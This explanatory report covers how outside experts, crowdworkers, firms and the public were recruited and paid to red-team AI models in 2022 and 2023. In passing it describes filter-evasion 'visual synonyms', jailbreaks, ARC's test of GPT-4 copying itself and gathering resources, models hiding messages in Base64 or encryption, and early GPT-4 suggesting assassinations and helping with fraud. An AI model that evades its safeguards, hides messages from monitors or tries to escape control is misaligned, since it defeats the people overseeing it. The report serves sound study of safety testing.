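# How outside experts were recruited, paid and bound when they tested AI models in 2022 and 2023

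## Who tested AI models from outside the companies, and when

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that its developer can find and reduce its flaws. A red-teamer might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or look for wordings that get past a picture generator's filters. In 2022 and 2023, several developers, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Meta, gave part of this work to people who were not their employees, in some cases months before the public could use the model. The developers largely decided which external red-teamers to admit, what to pay them, what they had to keep secret, which version of the model they could test and for how long.

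Red teaming came to AI from computer security, where a red team attacks a system the way a real intruder would. The Frontier Model Forum's undated paper *What is Red Teaming?* defines it broadly, as any structured probing of an AI system for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to its infrastructure. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers used the term loosely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* concedes in a footnote that the company also made ample use of stress testing and boundary testing, which look for edge cases and do not imitate an attacker. OpenAI kept "red team" for simplicity and because it had used the term with its testers, but said it was working on clearer terms, partly to avoid giving false assurance.

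In this report, a campaign is one round of red teaming on a particular model or product. A system card is the developer's published report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards. Mitigation is developers' term for a change meant to reduce harmful behaviour, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

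### Four kinds of outside tester

Most of the people in this history were experts, such as chemists or disinformation researchers, whom developers invited to test unreleased models because of their specialist knowledge. For GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, the experts' fields included nuclear risks, cybersecurity, education and healthcare.

Crowdworkers take short paid tasks through an online labour platform and usually need no specialist credentials. Anthropic relied on them for its 2022 study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Crowdworkers can produce many attacks on a model, but they are unlikely to know whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work.

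Evaluation organisations test models using their own questions and methods. The best-known case from these years is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. According to OpenAI, ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether such a program, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. The versions ARC tried in these preliminary experiments were ineffective at the task. ARC's team for this work, ARC Evals, described its purpose as providing "early warnings of models with dangerous capabilities"; it later left ARC and became the nonprofit METR. OpenAI counted ARC's work as part of its expert red teaming, so the boundary between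 evaluation organisations and invited experts is blurry here.

Developers can also have the public test a model, by opening it to anyone at an event or by offering bounties for flaws. People who attack a released chatbot and post the jailbreaks they find do something similar without any arrangement with the developer.

Early users and paid annotators are easy to confuse with outside testers. Early users try a product before its general release, but nobody has asked them to attack it. OpenAI engaged over a thousand such users across three months for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, according to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). A separate trial with Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind people, grew from nearly 200 testers to 16,000. They did find faults, and one reported that the system had confidently described a menu item that was not on the menu.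 OpenAI also had some paid annotators try to get around GPT-4's safeguards, and trained the model on the results. That work is red teaming in any ordinary sense, but OpenAI kept the title "red teamer" for its experts, whom it thanked by name, so the label depended on a person's standing as well as the task.

### Why developers wanted outsiders

Developers could test a model more cheaply by having employees or another model attack it. Google DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for its chatbot Gopher, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that the various methods produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies. Outside testing takes staff time and money, and it gives people outside the company access to unreleased technology. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a white paper by OpenAI staff,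 gives the fullest explanation of why a company would still use outside testers, and it lists four purposes.

One purpose of outside testing is to discover new risks. Testers of GPT-4 found that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. OpenAI then tested whether one copy of a model could encrypt or compress a message that another model could read. Ahmad and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks do not help at this stage because nobody yet has enough experience with the system to know what a good benchmark would measure.

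Outsiders also tested the safeguards. Testers of OpenAI's image generators found that they could get forbidden pictures by using innocent words, such as "red liquid" for blood. OpenAI calls these visual synonyms. Ahmad and colleagues write that the company strengthened its defences against them before deploying an earlier generator. But OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that visual synonyms also worked on early versions of the newer model, so the safeguards needed testing again.

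Recognising some risks takes specialist knowledge. Medically trained testers of GPT-4V pointed out that the right side of a scan shows the left side of the patient, and that the model did not reliably follow this convention. An engineer without that training could easily have passed an answer that named the wrong side of the body. A chemist testing GPT-4 connected it to a set of tools, including a molecule search, a chemical synthesis planner and a check on whether a supplier sold a given compound. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the model used these tools to find alternative chemicals that were for sale. The chemist then tried to buy one, and the package arrived at the chemist's home, although the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address. OpenAI noted that the drug was a harmless starting point and that someone could repeat the procedure with a dangerous one.

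The last purpose is independent assessment, on the view that outsiders make the results more credible by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. This is the hardest of the four to credit in full, because OpenAI chose the make-up of the group, the model version and the instructions in its own campaigns, and Ahmad and colleagues list all three among the choices involved in designing a campaign. Their account of the four purposes is also retrospective, dating from late 2024. When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI said it used experts because high-risk areas needed specialist judgement and because some risks were not yet well understood. Those reasons match the domain-knowledge and new-risk purposes. OpenAI added that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans or policies. Ahmad and colleagues end their white paper by conceding that red teaming also needs thresholds set from outside and some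 accountability for the risks it uncovers.

### The campaigns

The main campaigns and related arrangements of the two years, in rough order:

| Date | Model or event | Testers from outside |
|---|---|---|
| From February 2022 | DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator | Invited researchers |
| 2022 | Anthropic's study of attacks on language models | Crowdworkers |
| From August 2022 | GPT-4, OpenAI's language model | Invited experts in a dozen or so fields |
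| By March 2023 | GPT-4, tested for the ability to copy itself and gather resources | Alignment Research Center |
| Six months in 2023 | Anthropic's models, tested for help with biological weapons | Biosecurity experts |
| July 2023 (release) | Llama 2, Meta's language model | Contract workers and outside vendors, alongside Meta's employees |
| August 2023 | Models from several companies, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas | Members of the public |
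| September 2023 (launch) | OpenAI Red Teaming Network | A standing pool: vetted testers whom OpenAI can call on repeatedly |
| September 2023 (system card) | GPT-4V | Invited experts |
| October 2023 (system card) | DALL-E 3 | Invited experts |

These dates mark different things. For DALL-E 2 and GPT-4, they show when OpenAI began bringing people in. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) puts the DALL-E 2 invitations in February, while OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) gives only "early 2022". The first trusted users followed in April, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). OpenAI had made preliminary risk assessments for two earlier systems, GPT-3 and the programming model Codex, but it counts DALL-E 2 as the start of its external red teaming.

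GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, the month OpenAI started recruiting experts. For most of the testing period, the experts worked with changing versions of the model. OpenAI's system card compares two of them: GPT-4-early, which had minimal safety mitigations, and GPT-4-launch, the released version. OpenAI gives no dates for ARC's test. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) is dated 17 March 2023 and covers Anthropic's Claude as well as GPT-4, so ARC was working with two rival developers at about the same time.

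The table gives publication dates for Llama 2, GPT-4V and DALL-E 3, which were tested earlier. OpenAI began giving early access to GPT-4V in March 2023, half a year before the system card, and it red-teamed DALL-E 3 "at various points in the development process". The GPT-4V card also helps date the Red Teaming Network, because its bibliography lists the network's web page as accessed on 24 September 2023.

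Microsoft's testing of Bing Chat, its search chatbot and the first Microsoft product to use GPT-4, is missing from the table because it was mostly internal. Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022. More than 20 specialists from across the company, in fields such as law, security and engineering, then probed the raw model, and more than 50 took part in a second round of weekly sessions on the chatbot itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the Microsoft group also gave a few national-security specialists access during the first round and interviewed them about what they saw. These specialists may count as outside testers, but it is unclear from the Forum's account who employed them. The other testers were staff who already had salaries and duties to their employer, so questions of recruitment, pay and secrecy hardly arose.

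### What companies and testers have made public

Most public information about these campaigns comes from the companies that ran them. System cards are the main documents, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reprints the one for GPT-4. In its cards, OpenAI described the areas of risk, thanked testers by name and gave examples of their findings, which it called cherry-picked in GPT-4's case. The case studies collected by the Frontier Model Forum are also company accounts. Anthropic's, on biology, gives the hours spent with experts but doesn't name them. These sources are good evidence of what a developer did in outline and what it wanted known, but they are less reliable on details. For example, OpenAI's card gives the number of GPT-4 testers as "more than 50", while the Forum's paper gives it as 41.

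The documents can also change after publication. OpenAI must have revised the GPT-4 card after the model's release, because in the copy on its website it thanks a software engineer for reporting a flaw involving DALL-E 3, a system whose own card appeared about seven months later.

Journalists and testers provide the other evidence. Press reports are only partly independent of the companies. In its article on DALL-E 2, for example, Vox quoted two OpenAI policy researchers and nobody whom it identified as a tester. Some GPT-4 testers later gave interviews or published accounts, and these are the best source for what the work was like and what OpenAI told testers. It is harder to know how typical these accounts are. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to reveal specified information, can keep a tester from talking at all, and those who do talk may have had unusual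 experiences or unusual freedom.

No developer appears to have published a full contract with an outside tester from these years, a schedule of what it paid invited experts, or the complete reports those experts submitted. In a white paper, Ahmad and colleagues list details that a developer "might choose to disclose", such as the versions tested, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples, but they do not include contracts or pay. There is a safety argument for withholding the reports. Ahmad and colleagues warn of information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm, such as a little-known jailbreak. That argument does not apply to pay rates or confidentiality clauses, about which the public has only a few general statements from the companies and what individual testers have chosen to tell.

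## How testers were found and chosen

OpenAI staff first decided which risks to examine, then invited experts who had researched or worked on those risks. One GPT-4 tester, however, was a customer who asked to join. Anthropic brought in a biosecurity firm, and Meta used a mix of its own employees, contract workers and outside experts.

### Invited researchers

Vox reported that OpenAI invited 23 external researchers to test DALL-E 2. Vox did not name them or say how many accepted. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the broadcaster KQED that the company had worked with people at universities and civil society organisations who were already thinking about disinformation, bias, violent content and harmful images involving children.

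The GPT-4 group is much better documented. In the system card, OpenAI lists 13 fields in which it mainly looked for testers: fairness, alignment research (how to make AI systems do what their designers intend), trust and safety work in industry, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. It chose these fields partly because earlier models had shown problems in them and partly because users were taking an interest in them. OpenAI says it used "expert" to cover people with lived experience as well as those with professional knowledge.

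Ahmad and colleagues write that a developer's own teams generally choose the first topics, because they have seen the early test results and know what to expect of the model. Outside testers can then add to the list. Because staff chose first, someone working on a problem that OpenAI's staff had not thought of was unlikely to be invited. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it had more use for people who knew about misleading images and about bias in pictures.

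Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, an article for the *Financial Times*, gives the best picture of who these people were. Murgia lists 14 testers whom the newspaper interviewed, including these eight:

| Tester | Position in 2023 | Country | Specialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew White | Associate professor, University of Rochester | US | Computational chemistry |
| Lauren Kahn | Research fellow, Council on Foreign Relations | US | Military uses of AI |
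| Anna Mills | English instructor at a community college | US | Effects on students' learning |
| Nathan Labenz | Co-founder of Waymark | US | AI video editing |
| Paul Röttger | Doctoral student, Oxford Internet Institute | UK | Detecting online hate speech |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Professor, Universitat Politècnica de València | Spain | Evaluating AI software |
| Roya Pakzad | Founder of Taraaz, a nonprofit | US and Iran | Technology and human rights |
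| Boru Gollo | Lawyer at TripleOKlaw | Kenya | Opportunities for AI in Kenya |

Ten of the 14 testers had a university or college affiliation. Nine were in the United States, two in Spain and one in Britain; the other two were Pakzad and Gollo. The 14 are only the testers who agreed to talk to a newspaper, about a third of those OpenAI thanked by name, so the proportions are rough.

Professional networks seem to have influenced who became a tester. Two of Murgia's 14 were at Carnegie Mellon University, and two were at the same research institute in Valencia. Heather Frase, another of the 14, worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Andrew Lohn, also a tester, had co-written a report on AI and disinformation that the centre published and OpenAI cites in the system card. Three more people on OpenAI's list of testers, Steven Basart, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas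 Mazeika, co-wrote a 2024 paper on red teaming that Ahmad and colleagues cite. OpenAI may have asked testers to suggest colleagues, a common way to find specialists, but these fields are small and some overlap would have occurred anyway.

### A customer who asked

Nathan Labenz became a tester by asking. His company, Waymark, makes video advertisements with AI, and in 2022 it was one of OpenAI's smaller customers. It had a record of giving useful feedback, so OpenAI let it try GPT-4 in a preview for customers. Labenz told the podcast 80,000 Hours in November 2023 that an OpenAI employee then called to ask how the new model might fit into Waymark's work, and that he came away thinking OpenAI did not realise how powerful the model was. He said he asked to join a safety review if there was one, and OpenAI sent him an invitation to the red team's channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

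OpenAI was evidently willing to take a volunteer. But the model was secret, so only someone who already had access to it could have known to volunteer.

Labenz thought the red team was "not that good of an effort". He looked up the other members on LinkedIn and found that they were accomplished, but few seemed to know how to get good results from a language model, which in 2022 still took careful wording. When one tester reported no improvement over GPT-3, Labenz thought the tester must be using the model wrongly. He answered such reports by posting prompts that worked much better.

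This is one man's memory of events a year earlier, and OpenAI had removed him from the programme, so he had some reason to think badly of it. But he also went on to praise much of OpenAI's later safety work, and OpenAI admits a similar problem in a footnote to the system card. It says its experts found the base model, a version trained only to predict text, hard to use effectively. Choosing testers for their knowledge of chemistry or law did not guarantee that they could bring out the model's abilities in those subjects.

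People with both skills were scarce. Daniel Rohrer, a security executive at Nvidia, told *Forbes* that the number of security professionals who knew how to game AI systems was "vanishingly small" (Shrivastava, 2023, *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI*). A developer could choose subject experts and train them, as Anthropic did when it taught its biosecurity experts to jailbreak its models, or it could take on someone like Labenz, who had the technique but no particular specialism.

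A customer recruited as a tester may also hold back findings to protect the business relationship. Labenz knew that GPT-4 would still help with a certain kind of fraud after its release, but he kept the details to himself for months. He did not want to encourage criminals, but he also mentioned not wanting to damage the relationship with OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website.

### Specialist firms and mixed groups

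For biology, Anthropic turned to Gryphon Scientific, a firm that specialised in biosecurity. Gryphon had worked with developers of language models since February 2023, according to *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), submitted to a forum held by US Senator Chuck Schumer. Anthropic made the first approach. Gryphon's work may have been part of the 150 hours of biology testing in Anthropic's case study for the Frontier Model Forum, since the dates overlap.

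In this arrangement, the developer chose the firm, which then chose the testers. Gryphon used staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. One had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and so had the rare expertise needed to tell that the model's advice on common problems with the virus was as good as a postdoctoral researcher's.

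Gryphon's staff also wrote their own test, with several dozen questions covering every stage of a biological attack, from choosing an agent to picking a time and place. They asked each question at least ten times because a language model's answers vary. An invited expert with a few spare hours could hardly have done this much work. The models answered almost all of the questions accurately at least some of the time.

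The firm then also recruited experts. In a second project for Anthropic, it held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to find kinds of misuse that developers might overlook, such as destroying an ecosystem or reconstructing passages removed from sensitive scientific papers. Casagrande says these experts gave their opinions on dangerous scenarios and on the gaps in knowledge that currently prevent those scenarios. They may never have used a model, so counting them as testers would be wrong.

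A firm can use the same methods with different developers, and by December 2023 Gryphon was working with several. These developers were also its clients, so it had a reason to stay on good terms with them, but there is no sign that this softened its conclusions. Casagrande told the forum that leading models could already provide information useful for making a biological weapon, and that this was an unpleasant surprise.

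Meta assembled a much larger and more mixed group for Llama 2. Shrivastava reports that it had 350 members, including external experts, contract workers and an internal team of about 20 employees, but does not say how many came from outside. *Forbes* dates the hiring to July 2023, the month Meta released the model, although much of the testing must have happened earlier. The testers asked how to evade taxes, start a car without a key and set up a Ponzi scheme. People without specialist credentials can recognise a bad answer to questions like these, so Meta could use many of them. This makes the 350 hard to compare with OpenAI's group of specialists.

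### How many people tested GPT-4

OpenAI thanks exactly 41 people as testers in the system card's acknowledgements, which helps to explain the gap between its figure of "more than 50" experts and the Frontier Model Forum's figure of 41.

The Forum's number probably comes from that list. The Forum describes the recruits in almost exactly OpenAI's words, but changes "reached out to" researchers and professionals to "recruited 41" of them. In the newspapers, Murgia writes of 50 experts and Shrivastava of about 50, but both also draw on the system card, so their figures aren't independent either. That leaves two figures to reconcile, both from OpenAI.

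OpenAI may not have named every tester. People with sensitive jobs might have preferred to stay off the list. OpenAI thanks those who tested its models "at early stages", so it may have left out people who joined late. A few other unnamed testers could be staff of the Alignment Research Center, since OpenAI treated the centre's test as part of its expert red teaming.

OpenAI may instead have counted advisers as well as testers. Right after the 41 testers, it thanks 14 people for comments on drafts. One of them, Sam Manning, is on both lists, so adding the other 13 would bring the total to 54, which fits "more than 50". But this is a guess from arithmetic, and OpenAI says elsewhere in the card that working with its 50-odd experts allowed it to test the model's behaviour, which is more than commenting on a draft.

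Labenz remembers a smaller effort than either figure suggests. He describes a small group with little engagement, in which he wrote about half of all the posts for a time. His account and OpenAI's could both be accurate, since some of the 41 may have joined after he left. Labenz took part for two months, while Murgia gives six months for the whole exercise, and OpenAI kept recruiting for some of that time. According to Shrivastava, OpenAI hired Gollo a month before the launch of ChatGPT, which puts the hiring at around the end of October.

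The testers also spent very different amounts of time on the work. Those who spoke to the *Financial Times* each put in 10 to 40 hours over several months. Labenz dropped everything else and tested around the clock, so a colleague who did ten hours in total would have seemed to him not to be taking part.

Without a dated list of members, nobody outside OpenAI can say how many people were testing at any one time, how many declined an invitation, or how many signed up and did very little. Even the higher figure of 50 people averages only about four for each of the 13 fields.

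### Who was missing, and whether it mattered

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that choosing testers for their research or experience favoured people with a lot of higher education or time in industry. The testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the US, Canada and the UK. OpenAI thought this had probably affected how the testers interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. It also thought that its way of finding researchers favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

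The outside testers OpenAI recruited for GPT-4 mostly shared the blind spots of its own staff, which they might otherwise have corrected. In its 2022 document on the risks of DALL-E 2, quoted in Centific's *A Solution to DALL·E 2's AI Bias Problem*, OpenAI said that the safety analysts it employed to monitor how people used the system were mostly in the US, and that it hired them partly for their English. It acknowledged that this left them less able to judge content from other countries, and even from some parts of the US.

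One of the exceptions, Roya Pakzad, wrote prompts in English and Farsi to test how GPT-4 treated gender, race and religion, with particular attention to head coverings. The model produced overt stereotypes about marginalised communities, even in its later versions. Pakzad also found that it invented a higher proportion of names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Making that comparison required a tester who could write and check prompts in both languages.

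OpenAI's published measurements would not have revealed the gap. OpenAI reports in the system card that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding one kind of invented answer and 29 points higher at avoiding another, but it does not break the results down by language. It urges other developers at the end of the card to test their safeguards in several languages.

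Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only tester from Africa. OpenAI hired him to test GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4 for stereotypes against Africans and Muslims. Shrivastava reports that Gollo got ChatGPT to list ways to kill a Nigerian, and that OpenAI removed this response before the public could use the chatbot. Gollo told Murgia that the model at one point "acted like a white person talking to me", and that questions about a particular group could produce a prejudiced answer.

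An American tester could have thought of the prompt about killing a Nigerian, and an automatic filter could have caught the answer. But a tester from outside the group in question could easily read a condescending reply and see nothing wrong with it.

Neither set of tests proves that a more diverse group would have found many more problems. Murgia gives no figures for how often the model invented facts in either language, and nobody ran the same tests with a second group. But with one African tester and a single reported comparison in Farsi, OpenAI had little chance of learning whether the reported faults were isolated. The bias towards risks that academics and companies already worried about is even harder to check, because the results don't cover risks that nobody looked for.

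### Private invitations and open calls

Secrecy was OpenAI's best reason for choosing testers privately. GPT-4 was unannounced, and a public appeal for testers would have revealed it to rivals. The early versions were also dangerous to hand out. Labenz found that the first version he used would help with anything, and when he posed as a violent opponent of AI, it suggested assassinations and named targets. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this kind of testing calls for strict control over access. People with a public reputation and an employer are easier to trust than strangers who answer an advertisement.

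Speed is a weaker argument for choosing such a narrow group. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its training and was still hiring testers in the third month, so it had time to find more people who could test the model in languages other than English. Secrecy did not require a narrow group either. OpenAI found Gollo and Pakzad without advertising, and it could have found others like them in the same way.

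Private selection also raises a question of fairness, which Ahmad and colleagues call "picking early winners". Testers often have research or business interests of their own, and months of early access to a model can give them a lead over others in their field. A chemist studying AI and drug design or the founder of an AI video company would gain a lot from such access. An open call gives more people a chance at this advantage, though it does not remove it.

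The usual argument for open recruitment is that a company cannot invite experts on a problem it has not thought of. Google Research tries to address this with its *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, a worldwide competition to find harmless-sounding prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Google Research wants entrants from many countries and cultures because it hopes to discover "unknown unknowns".

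The largest open test of these years took place at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, where eight companies let more than 2,000 people attack their models. According to Shrivastava, the companies hesitated because they feared for their reputations, and agreed only after the organisers promised that participants would not know whose model they were attacking. Participants found about 2,700 flaws in nearly 17,000 conversations. Some got a model to contradict itself or do false arithmetic, while others obtained instructions for secretly watching someone. The event brought in far more people than OpenAI could have invited, though a crowd of hackers in Las Vegas has its own biases. People with a few minutes at a convention are also more likely to find simple faults than the problems that Gryphon's virologists were looking for.

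Public events also come late in development, and *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) includes the criticism that they limit the public to evaluating systems that companies have already built. The same was largely true of the experts OpenAI invited to test GPT-4, since it began recruiting them in the month training finished. But they had more influence than the crowd at DEF CON because they saw the model before its release.

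A developer can also advertise for testers in public, vet the applicants and give them private access without saying which model they will test. OpenAI issued such a call in September 2023. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, it worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries who spoke 45 languages between them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. The open call probably helped OpenAI recruit them, but by then the company was also far larger and better known, and could draw on users around the world.

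## What testers were paid, and how they were protected from harmful material

OpenAI paid most of the GPT-4 testers whom Murgia interviewed about $100 an hour, according to several of them. Testers worked 10 to 40 hours each, so one on that rate earned $1,000 to $4,000. If OpenAI had paid all 41 testers it thanked by name on the same terms, the total would have been $41,000 to $164,000. The higher figure covers 1,640 hours, less than a year's work for one full-time employee.

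These totals are only illustrative, because at least one tester was paid nothing. Nathan Labenz writes in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay from November 2023, that he took no money for his work on GPT-4. He heard that others were getting $100 an hour, possibly up to a cap, but nobody at OpenAI mentioned pay to him and he never asked. He also says he worked 80 hours a week for two months, or roughly 700 hours. At $100 an hour with no cap, he would have earned about $70,000, more than two-fifths of the highest estimate for all 41 testers.

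It is unclear whether OpenAI paid the researchers it invited to test DALL-E 2 earlier in 2022. Vox's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, does not mention a fee. The testers' accounts of being paid $100 an hour all concern GPT-4, not DALL-E 2.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Much more is known about what Anthropic paid, because its researchers published the terms. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 324 US workers who attacked the company's models between November 2021 and June 2022. Anthropic found 307 of them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for set fees, and 17 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace.

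On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 per task of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two tasks an hour, so they earned at least California's minimum wage of $15 an hour. The Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour. OpenAI's rate for experts was $100 an hour, five times what the freelancers earned.

Before each conversation, the worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. The worker then tried to make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At every turn the assistant gave two answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Anthropic assigned the models at random and did not tell workers which one they were attacking.

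The workers tested 12 models, four types in three sizes each. The first type, the plain models, had no special safety measures. Anthropic gave the second type, the prompted models, 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant to imitate. The third type wrote 16 answers and offered the worker the two that a separate program scored as least harmful. That program had learned from the workers' own choices between answers. Anthropic trained the fourth type by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for answers that the program scored well.

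The workers made 38,961 attacks in all:

| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Best of 16 answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

Almost half of the attacks targeted a single model, the largest prompted one, because Anthropic used those conversations to train the scoring program. So the workers were producing training data for safer models as well as looking for flaws. Ganguli and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning got harder to attack as they got bigger, while the other three types did not. The models that chose from 16 answers were the hardest to attack at any size, though often because they gave evasive replies.

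The crowdworkers cost Anthropic at least $60,000, or about $1.50 an attack. With engineering and computing, the whole project cost at least ten times as much. At two tasks an hour, or about ten conversations, the 38,961 conversations would have taken about 3,900 hours, possibly fewer because some people worked faster. For $60,000, OpenAI could have bought 600 hours of its experts' time.

Cheap labor had drawbacks. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, changing the group and the term's first letter each time. Ganguli and colleagues attributed this to the pay, since people on Mechanical Turk earn more by finishing more tasks. They were also unsure whether workers who asked for bomb-making instructions could tell if the answer was any good. None of the attacks tried to get the models to write harmful computer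 code, although the models had been trained on code. Anthropic's own staff found another kind of attack missing from the workers' data, which was to ask the model to play a malevolent character.

Ganguli and colleagues suggested asking specialist organisations to test models on subjects that crowdworkers could not judge. The following year, Anthropic approached Gryphon Scientific to do this for biology.

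### Paying for results

Companies often pay outsiders for each security flaw they report, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. OpenAI (2023) announced one on 11 April, four weeks after it released GPT-4. Rewards ranged from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones. Bugcrowd, a company that runs such programmes, handled the reports and payments.

A day later, Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* that more than 500 people had signed up and had found 14 flaws. The average payment was $1,287.50, but one payment of $6,500 had raised it, and most were between $200 and $300.

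OpenAI's bounty paid for reports of faults in areas such as logins, payments and plug-ins, but not for most of what red-teamers looked for. The rules, quoted by TechTarget, made anything to do with the content of prompts and answers "strictly out of scope" unless it also had a security impact that OpenAI could verify. Before GPT-4 was released, the chemist Andrew White got it to suggest a new nerve agent. Someone who got the same answer from the released model in April 2023 would have earned no bounty.

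OpenAI's reason was that problems of model safety are "not individual, discrete bugs", which is fair. A programmer can usually repair a faulty login page and check that the repair works, but a model that refuses one wording of a dangerous request may still answer another. People also disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. Ganguli and colleagues assigned three reviewers to each attack in a sample of 1,000 to rate how far it had succeeded. Agreement between the reviewers' ratings and the attacker's own was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. A company that paid by result would have to settle many such disagreements.

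OpenAI later got round the problem by setting a precise target. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the company's questions on biological and chemical safety, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. When OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems in March of that year, it still excluded jailbreaks, apart from those covered by occasional private campaigns like the one for GPT-5.

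### What each kind of pay encourages

Hourly pay compensates testers even when they find nothing, which is useful to developers because they need to know what a model cannot do as well as what it can. It also suits slow, open-ended work, such as comparing how a model answers in English and Farsi. The risk is that testers prolong the work or make little effort. OpenAI's testers had little to gain from that on such a small job, and $100 an hour might well have mattered little to a professor employed full-time.

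A bounty encourages people to look for serious flaws that they can prove. Those who find nothing are not paid, so the developer gets many hours of searching for free. But bounties don't reward people for reporting that a model behaved well, or that it was slightly condescending to Kenyans. They can also reward speed over thoroughness. OpenAI's programme gave credit only for a unique flaw that led to a change in its code or settings, and the $25,000 prize for GPT-5 was for the first success.

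Unpaid testers need another reason to take part, such as curiosity, early access or a sense of duty, and Labenz had all three. He called early access "thrilling" and tested GPT-4 in every way he could think of, going well beyond what a client would have ordered. Few people could have given up two months as he did without savings or an understanding employer.

### Can a developer's paid testers be independent?

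Paying outside testers creates a conflict of interest, because a tester who hopes for more work has a reason to please the company, yet Ahmad and colleagues present outside testing as a way to reduce such conflicts. Leonard Tang runs Haize Labs, a firm that tested OpenAI's later model GPT-4o. In Sherwood's *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, Tang said that models needed to be tested by somebody "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". He also said that OpenAI had paid Haize Labs for its work and that Anthropic was a customer too.

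There is little sign that being paid stopped the GPT-4 testers from voicing criticism. Dan Hendrycks told Murgia that the field needed "much more robust safety evaluations" before models got access to the internet. Heather Frase called for a public register of incidents involving language models. Murgia does not say which interviewees were paid, but most were, so some of the criticism likely came from paid testers. Many of the testers also said that OpenAI had done a rigorous safety assessment. The interviews don't show whether they were right or were being generous to a client.

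Refusing a fee does not make a tester independent when the developer is also a supplier, a source of publicity or the only way to get access to the model. Labenz took no money and was the harshest critic of the project. He told OpenAI that GPT-4 was not close to being under control, though he supported its release. But he kept quiet about GPT-4's help with fraud, partly because he was concerned for his company's ties to OpenAI.

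According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all of its third-party assessors, though some decline because of their organisation's principles. Payment may be in cash or in credits for using OpenAI's models, and it never depends on the results. OpenAI treats red teaming as separate from these assessments, so individual red-teamers may not get the same terms. The document also doesn't cover what GPT-4's testers were offered three years earlier.

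Paying testers regardless of their results removes the most direct pressure on them, but they can still hope to be hired again, because OpenAI chooses its assessors. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), sent to the US standards agency, lists freedom from conflicts of interest among the criteria for joining the company's Red Teaming Network. The network offered its members pay, so OpenAI evidently did not consider being paid by the company a conflict.

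Paying no one would have been worse, because the programme would have depended even more on academics and others whose employers could spare their time. Working unpaid would have been hardest on independent researchers, people at small nonprofits and anyone who loses income by taking time off. Recruiting testers from outside the rich English-speaking countries would also have been harder.

In November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, protested against unpaid testing by putting a version online for anyone to use. They wrote in an open letter that OpenAI had promised them roles as early testers, red-teamers and creative partners, but was using hundreds of artists for unpaid testing and favourable publicity. OpenAI suspended access within hours. It said taking part was voluntary and the artists had no obligation to give feedback.

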